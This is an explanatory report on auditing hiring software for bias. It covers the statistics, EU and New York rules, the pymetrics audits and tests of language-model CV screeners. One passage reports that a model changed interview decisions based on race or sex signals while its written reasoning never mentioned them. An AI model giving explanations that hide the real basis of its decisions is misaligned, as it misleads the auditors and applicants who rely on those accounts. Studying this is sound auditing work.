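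*Co-designing for Compliance* (He, Baranowska and colleagues, 2026) describes how an employer and an independent third party can calculate selection rates without either holding a readable list of people's groups. Each applicant tells the third party which group they belong to. The third party's software turns the answer into a number, say 2, and adds a random number, say 57. It sends 59 to the employer, keeps −57 and deletes the original. The two parts add up to 2, but neither reveals it alone. Multi-party computation, a cryptographic technique, then calculates the group totals from the separated parts. People who decline to answer get a dummy value, so the employer can't tell who took part.

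The encryption adds almost no error: on synthetic data, He and colleagues' results differed from an ordinary calculation by about a billionth. The results are still subject to the bias of voluntary answers, and nobody can look at the stored labels to correct a mistake. The researchers also ran the method on 1.78 million applications to a large European job platform, which took 46 minutes. But the company acted as the third party and used only age and gender, which some users had already provided. The trial therefore provides little evidence about whether applicants would tell a stranger their ethnicity. The oldest age band also began at 38, so the test could not isolate discrimination against people over 50.

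### Sensitive data under the amended EU AI Act

EU data protection law normally forbids organisations from processing "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. Age and gender are not on the list, so the call centre can test for age bias under the ordinary rules, but it needs an exception to test for ethnic bias.

The EU AI Act originally gave one only to providers (roughly, developers) of high-risk systems, a class that includes recruitment tools. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that provision with a new Article 4a. It extends the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. An organisation may process special categories only where this is strictly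 necessary to detect and correct bias, and it must meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- Technical limits restrict reuse of the data, and the organisation applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, under strict controls that the organisation documents.
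- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it had to use these data and why other data would not have been enough.

The ban on access by other parties may mean that outside auditors have to give the employer their code to run and receive only the totals. It might also complicate encrypted pooling, because each organisation holds part of every label. He and colleagues rely on consent instead. Because applicants may feel unable to refuse an employer, they would give their consent to the third party, after learning whether they got the job. That timing protects applicants, but the hiring result can then influence who discloses.

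It is not entirely clear how far the new permission reaches. He and colleagues, writing before the text was final, thought the proposed exception would cover training, validation and testing data but not the monitoring of a system's live decisions. The adopted wording for users of high-risk systems does not have this limit, but the wording for developers of those systems still refers to the Act's rules on datasets. An employer therefore seems to have a clearer basis than its vendor for testing live decisions by ethnicity.

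Developers of high-risk systems have a duty to look for bias, but for employment systems it applies only from 2 December 2027, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). For everyone else, Article 4a is only a permission and does not require them to look for bias.

### From counts to a ratio and a test

Before calculating anything, the auditor has to decide what to count. The natural unit is often the person, because one person's applications are not independent of one another. The 1.78 million applications in He and colleagues' trial came from about 688,000 people, an average of 2.6 each. If the tool rejects one person ten times because of the same item in their CV, a test that treats these as ten separate pieces of evidence will understate the uncertainty in its result. The auditor must also choose which stage of hiring to measure. A hiring rate reflects recruiters'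 decisions as well as the screening tool's, so it can't stand in for the tool's selection rate.

The impact ratio can mislead if the group with the highest selection rate is very small. If a third group in the example had ten applicants and the tool selected seven, its 70 per cent selection rate would become the benchmark, and group A's ratio would fall to 0.71 because of a few people. The auditor should set a minimum group size in advance and report smaller groups separately instead of dropping them.

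A ratio also gives no indication of how easily chance could have produced it. The usual check is the *pooled two-proportion z-test*:

z = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) ÷ √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two groups' selection rates, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are their numbers of applicants, and *p* is the selection rate for both groups combined. The denominator is the typical gap that chance would produce if the tool treated both groups alike. By convention, a *z* above 1.96 or below −1.96 is statistically significant, because chance alone would produce a value that extreme about 5 per cent of the time.

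In the example, *p* is 0.44:

| | 1,000 people per group | 50 people per group |
|---|---|---|
| Selected | 500 and 380 | 25 and 19 |
| Impact ratio | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Typical chance gap | 2.2 percentage points | 9.9 percentage points |
| *z* | 0.12 ÷ 0.0222 = 5.4 | 0.12 ÷ 0.0993 = 1.2 |
| Probability of a gap this large by chance | Less than one in ten million | About 23 per cent |

The result from the smaller sample is inconclusive and does not show that the tool is fair. Its 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of gaps reasonably compatible with the data, runs from group B being 7 points ahead to 31 points behind. At these selection rates, the gap would become statistically significant with about 132 people in each group. For very small counts, the auditor should use Fisher's exact test, which calculates the probability directly instead of approximating it.

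A large *z* does not necessarily mean a large bias either. The call centre's tool forwards 30 per cent of its 600 younger applicants and 15 per cent of its 400 older ones, which also gives a *z* of 5.4, although its impact ratio is 0.5. With 100,000 people per group, even selection rates of 50 and 49 per cent give a *z* of 4.5. The auditor needs to report the ratio, the gap in percentage points and the confidence interval together.

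If an auditor sends queries one at a time and stops as soon as *z* passes 1.96, false alarms will occur far more than 5 per cent of the time, because *z* moves up and down by chance as the answers come in. Pitsiorlas and colleagues designed a procedure for stopping early. The auditor first fixes a tolerance, such as a gap of five percentage points. After every answer, the procedure compares how well the data fit a gap above the tolerance with how well they fit one within it. The audit ends when one fits much better or when the auditor runs out of queries.

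The test was often inconclusive for tools with a gap near the tolerance. Equal opportunity was harder to test because it compares only qualified people, which leaves a smaller sample. Only 100 of the call centre's 1,000 applicants are both older and qualified. Pitsiorlas and colleagues do not claim exact error rates for their stopping rule, so an auditor should first try it on simulated tools with known gaps.

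### Correcting for many comparisons

An auditor who tests enough groups, jobs and metrics will find apparent bias even in a tool that has none. With 20 independent tests at the 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 per cent.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 per cent significance threshold by the number of tests. It is strict, so it misses real biases, especially in small groups. The milder Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the results it flags. With *m* tests, the auditor sorts the *p*-values (the probabilities of results at least as extreme as those observed if chance alone were at work) from smallest to largest. The auditor then finds the largest *k* for which the *k*th value is at most 0.05 × *k*/*m*, and flags the first *k* results.

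Suppose three of ten tests give *p*-values of 0.001, 0.008 and 0.012, and the other seven give values above 0.05. The limits for the three smallest are 0.005, 0.010 and 0.015, so the procedure flags all three. Bonferroni's limit is 0.005 for every test, so it flags only the first.

Neither correction works if the auditor leaves out tests that found nothing. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) warn against "threshold-shopping" (adjusting the pass mark after seeing the results) and recommend fixing thresholds before the experiment. The auditor should also commit in advance to testing the employer's central promise, so that nobody can later hide that test among dozens of exploratory comparisons.

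### Pooling jobs, and splitting them apart

Suppose an employer uses the same tool for two jobs, and equal numbers from each group apply for each:

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 40% | 60% | 0.67 |
| Job 2 | 60% | 40% | 0.67 |
| Both jobs | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |

The pooled figures look perfect, yet the tool disadvantages group A in one job and group B in the other. He et al. recommend publishing two averages across jobs or departments, one weighted by size and one that counts every unit equally. Comparing them helps when a large, neutral department outweighs several small ones that all disadvantage the same group. But here the gaps of plus and minus 20 points cancel in both averages, so the auditor has to look at each job separately.

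Splitting the data can remove a gap as well as reveal one:

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job X | 480 of 800 (60%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 1.00 |
| Job Y | 40 of 200 (20%) | 160 of 800 (20%) | 1.00 |
| Both jobs | 520 of 1,000 (52%) | 280 of 1,000 (28%) | 0.54 |

Comparing people within each job is a form of *conditioning*, the idea behind conditional demographic parity. If applicants freely chose which job to apply for, the ratio of 0.54 is a false alarm about the screening tool. Group B does worse overall because most of its members applied for the job that is harder to get. But if the employer's software steered group B towards job Y, conditioning on the job hides the bias the auditor is looking for. The numbers would be identical in both cases, so the auditor has to find out how people came to apply for each job.

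It is safest to condition on something that the job really requires and the employer did not influence, such as a lorry licence for a driving job. Conditioning on anything the tool or its users produced, such as a recruiter's rating or the tool's own "suitability" score, risks hiding discrimination. If the tool marks older people down for suitability and then selects everyone above a cut-off, older and younger people with the same score will always get the same result.

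Auditors often use a regression to condition on many characteristics at once. A regression is a model that estimates the gap between groups while holding the other variables fixed. The same problem arises here but is harder to spot. It helps to report the raw gap first and then add the variables one by one. If a single variable makes the gap disappear, the audit's conclusion depends on whether that variable is legitimate.

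### Changing one thing and asking again

In a paired test, the auditor submits the same application twice, changing only a name, date of birth or other signal of group membership, and compares the results. Because the applications are otherwise identical, the auditor does not have to search for comparable people.

Suppose the auditor sends 400 CVs to the call centre's tool, each once with a date of birth that makes the applicant 30 and once with one that makes the applicant 55. The tool gives the same answer for 370 pairs. In 24 pairs it forwards only the younger version, and in 6 only the older. McNemar's test uses just the pairs that changed:

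z = (24 − 6) ÷ √(24 + 6) = 3.3

If the tool forwarded both versions in 176 pairs, it forwarded 200 younger and 182 older applicants in total. A two-proportion test that ignored the pairing would give a *z* of only 1.3. Pairing makes the test more sensitive because differences between one CV and the next no longer obscure the effect of age.

A paired test covers only the signal the auditor changes, so it misses barriers such as the call centre's diploma requirement. A comparison of real outcomes would detect the resulting gap but couldn't by itself establish the cause, so auditors should use both methods when they can.

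Yashwant and colleagues, most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, use language models to write the CVs. The models first write CVs with no personal details for both suitable and clearly unsuitable candidates, then add signals of sex, age, place of residence, language and disability. The unsuitable candidates are a useful control because, without them, a tool could pass the test by raising the score of everyone who carries a particular signal, including people who can't do the job.

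Their demonstration covered five jobs and used 500 pairs of CVs for each of nine sets of signals. A ranking model stood in for a commercial product. Of 90 results, 86 passed, four needed investigation and none failed. One set of signals shifted scores by an average of 0.0074 on a scale from 0 to 1. This was well within the tolerance of 0.02 but still statistically significant after correction.

The design makes those passes less reassuring. Every set changed at least two signals at once. The set with the significant shift described an older woman with a disability, so nobody can tell which signal mattered. Some sets added fluency in English, which may be a qualification.

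The ranking method is a more serious problem. It compared altered CVs only with others that had the same alteration. If the tool had deducted the same number of points from every older applicant, their order would not have changed, and the tool would have passed every test based on rank. The number of CVs entering the top ten also had to equal the number leaving it, so McNemar's test could never find an imbalance. It would be better to rank each altered CV, one at a time, against the same pool of ordinary applicants.

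Yashwant and colleagues recognise that a language model might accidentally change an applicant's apparent qualifications while adding a signal. They check for this by comparing the scores the ranking model gives the two versions, but this can't separate a change in qualifications from bias in the model. Independent human raters who don't know the purpose of the test could tell the two apart. The auditor should also submit some identical CVs twice, because a tool that gives different answers to the same CV will produce differences that have nothing to do with age or race.

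### Auditing one decision at a time

Paired tests can also use real applicants. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, scores each person twice, once as they are and once with the protected characteristics and their known proxies set to those of the favoured group:

Δ = score with real details − score with the favoured group's details

A negative Δ means that the person's group details lowered the score. If the change moves the person across the cut-off, the auditor flags the decision. The method needs only two queries per person and no access to the model's internals. But the auditor must know which inputs are proxies and be able to change them, which is much easier with a form than with the free text of a CV.

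Barach trained a model on census income data to stand in for a hiring tool. The audit flagged 8.0 per cent of decisions, but only 0.9 per cent were refusals that turned into acceptances. The rest were acceptances that turned into refusals. That is odd for a test that gives everyone the favoured group's details, and a good reason to check how the baseline was chosen. An auditor should therefore report the two directions separately.

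The method is mainly useful for choosing which cases people should review. If reviewers examined the 5 per cent of decisions with the largest shifts, they would find 55 per cent of the people wrongly refused, compared with 6 per cent if they chose cases by group membership. To find 80 per cent, they would have to examine 34 per cent of all decisions. Barach also reports that the size of the shift identifies flagged decisions far better than group membership does, but this is true almost by definition, because the shift causes the flag.

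In one case, a woman over 40 from a racial minority scored 28.1 and was refused. With the favoured group's details, she would have scored 66.3 and been accepted. The explanation attributes 9.8 points to sex, 7.2 to age and 4.5 to race, which together make up 21.5 of the roughly 38-point difference. The explanation comes from a simplified version of the model, so applicants should not treat such a breakdown as complete.

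Reversing every flagged decision raised the impact ratio for women from 0.078 to only 0.449. Barach explains that inputs labelled as merit, such as education and weekly hours, also correlate with sex. A Δ of zero therefore rules out bias only from the inputs that the auditor changed.

### Common failures and their symptoms

Many of these mistakes leave signs in the results, which an auditor can look for before reporting:

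| Failure | How it shows in the results |
|---|---|
| Too few people | A wide confidence interval that includes both equality and a serious gap |
| Repeat applications counted as separate people | The gap stays similar but loses significance when each person counts once |
| Wrong group labels | The gap changes when the auditor keeps only the most certain labels |
| Disclosure that depends on the result | People who disclosed have a different selection rate from applicants as a whole |
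| Opposite biases pooled together | The overall ratio is near 1, but ratios for single jobs are far from it |
| Conditioning on a biased variable | The gap vanishes when one variable enters, and that variable itself differs sharply by group |
| Unreported tests or shifting thresholds | The report gives no total number of tests, or its thresholds differ from those agreed beforehand |
| Altered CVs that differ in quality | Independent raters also prefer one version |
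| A tool that answers inconsistently | Identical CVs receive different results |
| An update during the audit | Selection rates jump on the date of a new version |
| Special treatment of the auditor | Resubmitted applications get different answers from those in the log, although the version is the same |

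## What audits of hiring tools have found and missed

The vendor pymetrics sold employers a screening tool and told them that every model it released complied with the four-fifths rule. One team of researchers later examined the tool, mainly by reading its code, and passed it. Another team later counted the tool's decisions and found that dozens of positions fell short of the rule.

### The vendor's claim and the first audit

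The software assessed applicants by how they played at least twelve short online games, not by their CVs. The games were based on psychological experiments and were meant to measure traits such as appetite for risk and processing speed. For each job, the employer had 50 to 100 of its best current staff play the same games. pymetrics then trained a model to distinguish their play from that of other people in its database, and the model recommended applicants who played like those staff.

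The company pymetrics said it tested each model before release on a "bias group", typically more than 10,000 past players who had given their sex and race, with equal numbers from each demographic group. It said it retrained or abandoned any model that failed the four-fifths rule. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) set out to test this claim in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*.

pymetrics paid for the audit. To limit the conflict of interest, the auditors' university received the money as a grant before they delivered any findings, and the contract let them publish unfavourable results after giving the company 30 days to fix a problem. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, though Wilson and colleagues state that these four did not write or alter the audit's methods or results.

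The auditors received the source code, internal manuals and the working files for seven completed client projects. pymetrics picked five of the projects at random and a sixth because the client had asked for extensive changes to the fairness test. Only the seventh came with its data, and the auditors focused mostly on that project.

The auditors of pymetrics found that the code calculated the impact ratio correctly and that no model used sex or race as an input. They tried and failed to get a biased model past the test by supplying doctored data about current employees. However, they found that the software let data scientists upload a model without testing it. To prevent this, pymetrics relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors thought reasonable.

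The audit also covered what happened when players skipped part of a game. The software filled each gap with the median result, and some groups had more gaps than others. Other ways of filling the gaps made little difference to the impact ratios of the one model the auditors could test.

Wilson and colleagues concluded that pymetrics had passed, with some large qualifications. They had agreed in advance not to question the choice of the four-fifths rule or examine combinations of race and sex. They did not check whether the games predict job performance or audit the company's yearly tests on real applicants. They also could not establish that the bias group resembled the applicants for any particular job.

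### Four million real applications

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses real applicants' results. pymetrics gave the researchers records of 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The company could have confidential information removed from the paper but could not veto the findings.

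They counted a position as showing adverse impact if a group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. "Adverse impact" is the US term for a disparity large enough to investigate, but it does not establish discrimination.

| Group | Selection rate, all positions pooled | Ratio from pooled rates | Ratio averaged across positions | Positions with adverse impact |
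|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 0.96 | 4 of 877 (0.5%) |
| Hispanic or Latino | 56.8% | 0.97 | 0.92 | 6 of 748 (0.8%) |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 0.87 | 47 of 883 (5.3%) |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 0.84 | 82 of 772 (10.6%) |

Every group passes the four-fifths rule when the positions are pooled, as pymetrics' own researchers had reported in an earlier study. When the positions are tested separately, 82 of the 772 with enough data (10.6 per cent) show adverse impact on Black applicants. Without the correction, 136 would. It is unknown how Black applicants fared in the other 974 positions.

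The 82 positions received 25.9 per cent of all applications from Black people, and 30.7 per cent of Black applicants applied for at least one of them. If the tool had recommended Black applicants for these positions as often as it recommended the most successful group, it would have recommended 11,513 more of their 39,986 applications. The equivalent figure for Asian applicants is 29,320 out of 115,317.

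Some coverage misreported these results. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, gives 26 per cent as a share of Black applicants, but it is a share of their applications. The article also treats adverse impact as proof that the system discriminated.

The pooled figures hid the problem because Black applicants' results elsewhere offset these losses. With the 11,513 missing recommendations added, their pooled selection rate would have been about 60 per cent, higher than the white rate. Interviewed in Smith's *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring* (2026), Bana compared the pattern to a model that favours a group for warehouse jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs. The comparison may overstate how often the bias reversed, since only four positions showed adverse impact on white applicants. Black applicants may instead have applied more often for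 positions where the tool recommended most people.

The two columns of ratios differ because they use different comparison groups. The pooled ratio compares everyone with white applicants, who did best overall. The averaged ratio compares each group with whichever group did best in each position. No group always came first, so even white applicants average less than 1. In the earlier example of two jobs that favoured opposite groups, the pooled ratio was 1.00, but each group's ratios for the two jobs average 0.83. An averaged ratio can therefore make a tool look worse for every group than it is, and a pooled ratio can hide a serious gap. The number of failing positions is more informative than either ratio.

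Black women did worse than these figures suggest. Among their applications, 43.8 per cent went to positions with adverse impact on Black women, and the figure for Black men was 35.4 per cent. Part of the increase arises because splitting each racial group by sex doubles the number of groups, which makes it more likely that one of them has a very high selection rate against which the others are compared. The first auditors had agreed to leave out these combinations of race and sex.

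The study has several other weaknesses. Only about 40 per cent of applicants reported their race, partly because employers decided whether pymetrics could ask. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted the harm, because many positions had too few responses to test. People who answered may also differ from those who didn't, which could bias the result in either direction. A statistically significant gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but the test does not establish that the true ratio is below 0.8, so the ratio for a few of the 82 positions may be slightly above 0.8. Only 16 per cent of applicants gave the United States as their country, and more than half gave none, so US employment law would not apply to every position.

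The researchers had no measure of how well anyone would have done the job, so they could not say whether the games predict performance, or whether a model with smaller gaps would have served employers equally well. They also don't know what caused the gaps. Bana told Smith she guesses that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. She also suspects that the models learned from workforces that were not very diverse.

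### Can both results be right?

The two audits are compatible because the first checked whether pymetrics tested its models on a reference group before release, while the second measured what happened to actual applicants.

A model might reward fast reactions, which slow with age. If the Black and white players in the bias group are equally old, they pass at equal rates and pymetrics releases the model. But if the Black applicants for a certain job are older than the white applicants, they will pass less often. pymetrics also used only 555 models for its 1,746 positions, so a model could treat groups evenly across all its positions combined but unevenly in one of them.

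Wilson and colleagues saw this risk but were reassured by pymetrics' statement that it retested models on real applicants and replaced any that failed. They had agreed not to audit that part of the process. The later results cast doubt on how well it worked, but don't prove the statement false, because pymetrics ran these checks once a year and may have replaced some of the failing models afterwards.

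So the promise that every model passed a test before release held, at least for the models the auditors saw. An employer would probably have taken it to mean that the tool would treat that employer's own applicants evenly. Trindel, one of the pymetrics employees who co-wrote the 2021 paper, explained elsewhere that compliance experts consider a hiring procedure fair only if it is free of both disparate treatment and disparate impact. A test on a reference group cannot show that a tool is free of disparate impact for a particular job. An auditor of the call centre's tool should therefore ask the vendor for results from call centre applicants, however good the tool's general certificate looks.

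pymetrics comes out of this badly partly because it let outsiders look. Most vendors publish nothing comparable, and Bommasani and colleagues worry that their own findings will discourage others from sharing data. They suggest that legislators consider requiring vendors to give researchers access.

### Rejected by every employer

The second team also studied people who applied to several employers that use the same vendor. They call it *systemic rejection* when the tool recommends against a person for every position they apply for. This happened to 10 per cent of people who applied for four positions and 4 per cent of those who applied for ten.

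The tool rejected 41.8 per cent of applications on average. If each decision were independent, four applications would all fail about 3 per cent of the time (0.418⁴), and ten would almost never all fail. Bommasani and colleagues made a more careful comparison using each position's rejection rate and, for every number of applications, found more systemic rejection than independent decisions would produce. The figure for ten applications is based on only 522 people, about 21 of whom the tool rejected everywhere, so it is much less certain than the figure for four, which is based on 35,712 people.

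The obvious cause is that pymetrics kept people's game results and reused them for 330 days. A bad result therefore counted in every application the person made to a pymetrics employer during that time. In 42 cases, different employers also shared the same model, so applying to a second one could only produce the same score.

Differences in applicants' strength can also make rejections cluster, even without a shared vendor. Suppose half of all applicants are weak and each employer rejects 70 per cent of them, while the other half are strong and each employer rejects 14 per cent of them. The average rejection rate is 42 per cent, close to the rate at pymetrics. Even if the employers decide separately and use different methods, 12 per cent of people who apply to four of them will be rejected by all four.

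To show that the vendor made a difference, Bommasani and colleagues compared their results with an earlier experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, who sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, rejections clustered no more than chance would predict. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because Kline and colleagues designed their CVs to be about equally appealing, which removed the differences in quality that would make real rejections cluster.

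A simulation gives better evidence that the rejected people were not hopeless candidates. When pymetrics ran 939 randomly chosen applicants through 495 of its models, each received recommendations from at least 52 of them. When the researchers included only models that similar applicants had encountered, a person had to apply to 25 to bring the risk of being rejected by all of them below 0.1 per cent. Ten would have been enough if the models had been independent.

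An employer's own auditor would never notice this. Ten employers could each promise an equal chance and pass an audit, even though someone who applied to all ten was in effect assessed only once. The people rejected everywhere may not share a race, sex or age, so discrimination law may not protect them.

### New York City's compulsory audits

New York City made audits of hiring software compulsory with Local Law 144, which it began enforcing on 5 July 2023. An employer may not use an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

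According to *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), the auditor must calculate each group's selection rate if the tool selects people, or the share of each group that scores above the median if the tool scores them. The auditor then calculates the impact ratios. The groups are the sexes, races and ethnicities that US employers already report on, and combinations of these. Age and disability are not included.

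The law sets no passing score, so an employer can keep using a tool with an impact ratio of 0.3 as long as it publishes the figure. News outlets nevertheless reported that companies would have to prove their software was free of racial and gender bias. If an employer says that its tool "complies with New York's bias audit law", applicants learn only that the tool was audited, not what the result was.

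Passing the four-fifths rule in such an audit may not be strong evidence that a tool is fair either. The scoring measure compares the share of each group that scores above the median, but employers often interview only the top few applicants. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The audit gives a ratio of 1.00, but if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers and they are all men, no woman gets an interview.

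Missing group labels can also hide a gap, as in the earlier example where rejected applicants were less likely to disclose their group. Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 audits published up to November 2024. Most showed no sign that the tool breached the four-fifths rule, but when the researchers allowed for people whose sex or race was unknown, they found that many of the tools could have breached it.

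The city's rules also make it easy to repeat the mistake that hid the gaps at pymetrics. Vendors may pool records from several employers, and Bommasani and colleagues point out that the official worked example appears to merge all the data before calculating a ratio. Cen and Alur (2024) note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules call for historical data but largely let the auditor decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

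Few employers have published audits of their hiring tools. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. Gerchick and colleagues searched for more than a year and found audits for about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500.

These numbers don't show how many employers broke the law. Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains that the law covers only software that "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement, and that employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer with no audit on its website may use no such tool, may believe that its recruiters have the final say, or may be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider cannot tell these cases apart. The published audits are also a selected sample,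 because an employer that dislikes its results has a reason to conclude that the law doesn't apply. In the reports the students found, 96 per cent of the impact ratios were above 0.8.

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* and concluded that New York City's Local Law 144 had failed to establish an effective auditing regime, partly because it does not clearly define its key terms.

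The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reached a similar conclusion about the city's enforcement in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective" and that 75 per cent of test calls to the complaints line went to the wrong place. According to a vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, the city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17. The city had received two complaints in two years.

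The small number of complaints is weak evidence that employers were complying. In the announcement that 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, the comptroller observed that applicants often don't know when software is screening them, so they rarely complain about it. The city has agreed to most of the recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

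### Language models that screen applicants

Many employers now use large language models to read CVs, often with an instruction not to consider race or sex. Earlier experiments suggested that such instructions work. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested whether these instructions still work when the prompt looks more like a real employer's.

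The researchers took just over a hundred real CVs from people in information technology and changed the names to suggest a Black or white man or woman. They then had the models decide whether to offer each candidate an interview. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a short reminder of the law to a detailed statement of fairness principles. Some prompts also included the company's name, its location and a description of its culture taken from its careers page. Others included an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates.

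| Prompt, always with an anti-bias instruction | Models | Gap in interview rates by race |
|---|---|---|
| No company details | Four open models | About 2 percentage points or less |
| Details of Meta added | Mistral Small 24B, an open model | 11 points in favour of Black candidates |
| Details of Meta added, yes-or-no answer | GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 to 9 points in favour of Black candidates |
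| The same, with reasoning before the answer | The same three | None measurable |
| The same, with reasoning and a "top 10%" rule | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash | The gap in favour of Black candidates returns |

The largest gap was 12 points when averaged over the four instructions, and it reached 15 with particular instructions. The models also favoured women over men, usually by less. Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's statements about welcoming "people from all backgrounds" caused the gaps, but the gaps were about as large after they deleted every such phrase.

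Removing names did not solve the problem. The models favoured anonymous CVs that mentioned an alumni group from Howard University or Morehouse College, both historically Black, over those that mentioned one from Georgetown or Emory. The researchers acknowledge that college names may signal things other than race.

The models' explanations did not reveal the bias. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when only the signal of race or sex was different, and its written reasoning never mentioned race or sex. An auditor who read such explanations to check a claim like "our AI ignores race and sex" would wrongly conclude that the claim was true.

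Studies disagree about how large these effects are. Karvonen and Marks cite a large 2025 study by An and colleagues that found racial and gender biases of only 1 to 2 per cent, even though its prompts included job descriptions and locations. The 2024 JobFair benchmark found a bias against men, as Karvonen and Marks did. Other researchers have found bias against candidates who disclose a disability. Karvonen and Marks mostly left out job descriptions, which a real employer would include, and used CVs from a single field. Developers have released newer models since. Their experiment is stronger evidence that small changes to a prompt can bring a bias back than evidence of the gap at any particular employer.

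The direction also differs from the pymetrics results, where Black applicants did worse. The two kinds of tool have little in common, since the pymetrics models never saw a name and learned from each employer's current staff. Human recruiters are a third case, and Bommasani and colleagues cite Kline and colleagues' estimate that there was discrimination against applicants with distinctively Black names in 7 per cent of the jobs in their experiment. A promise of equal chances also covers white and male applicants, and an auditor who tested only for bias against historically disadvantaged groups would have missed everything Karvonen and Marks found.

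Karvonen and Marks had more success with changing the models' internal workings. A language model represents the text it is reading as long lists of numbers, or vectors. The researchers averaged these vectors for texts about Black people and for texts about white people, and took the difference as the direction in which the model represents race. They did the same for sex. They then adjusted each vector **v** as the model read a CV:

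**v**′ = **v** − (**v** · **u** − *b*)**u**

Here **u** is the direction for race or sex, **v** · **u** measures how far the vector lies along it, and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups. The adjustment moves every candidate to that midpoint along **u** and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged.

In the open models, this reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every setting, and usually to below 1. It also worked for the CVs with college names, although the researchers had found the directions using different texts. It lowered scores on a general knowledge test by less than half a point for two of the models and by 3.7 points for the worst affected. The method requires access to a model's internals, so an employer that rents a commercial model cannot apply it. Such an employer can instead run the paired test on its own full prompt, with its real company description and selection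 rule, and repeat it whenever someone edits the prompt.

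## When US law treats a bias as discrimination

The employer in the two-group example selects 50 per cent of applicants from group A and 38 per cent from group B, an impact ratio of 0.76. In the United States, a ratio like that can lead to a lawsuit, but it rarely decides the case. If A and B are racial groups, the main federal law is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Separate statutes cover disability and, for people aged 40 or older, age. A rejected applicant can sue under Title VII for disparate treatment or for disparate impact, the American counterparts of direct and indirect discrimination.

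### Disparate treatment

A claim of disparate treatment concerns the reason for a decision. Chien and colleagues note that machine-learning researchers often treat it as a question of whether a protected attribute is among the inputs. That check would catch a filter on date of birth but miss an employer who picks a proxy to keep a group out, which the law also forbids.

Discrimination does not require a hostile motive. In *Automobile Workers v. Johnson Controls* (1991), a battery manufacturer had barred women who might become pregnant from jobs that exposed them to lead, saying it wanted to protect their future children. The Supreme Court held that this was still discrimination. The defences are narrow. An employer may insist on a particular sex, religion or national origin if the job genuinely requires it, but never on a particular race, and business necessity does not excuse intentional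 discrimination.

A ratio of 0.76 is weak evidence of disparate treatment on its own because it does not show why the gap exists. A paired test that changes only the name on a CV is more informative. If the result changes with the name, a court would still have to decide whose intent that reflects when the model learned the pattern from old data and the employer did not know about it. That question is not yet settled, which is one reason most arguments about screening software concern disparate impact.

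### Disparate impact, from Griggs to the 1991 statute

In the 1960s Duke Power, an electricity company, required a high school education or a pass in a general intelligence test as a condition of employment. The requirements disproportionately excluded Black people, and neither was significantly related to doing the work well. The lower courts found that the company had not intended to discriminate. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against the company anyway, reading Title VII to forbid practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation".

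In 1978, four federal agencies, including the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), turned this principle into detailed instructions. Their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures contain the four-fifths rule. Chien and colleagues write that the Supreme Court endorsed the rule in *Griggs*, but the Court decided that case seven years before the guidelines appeared. They are right that the EEOC has called the ratio "merely a rule of thumb".

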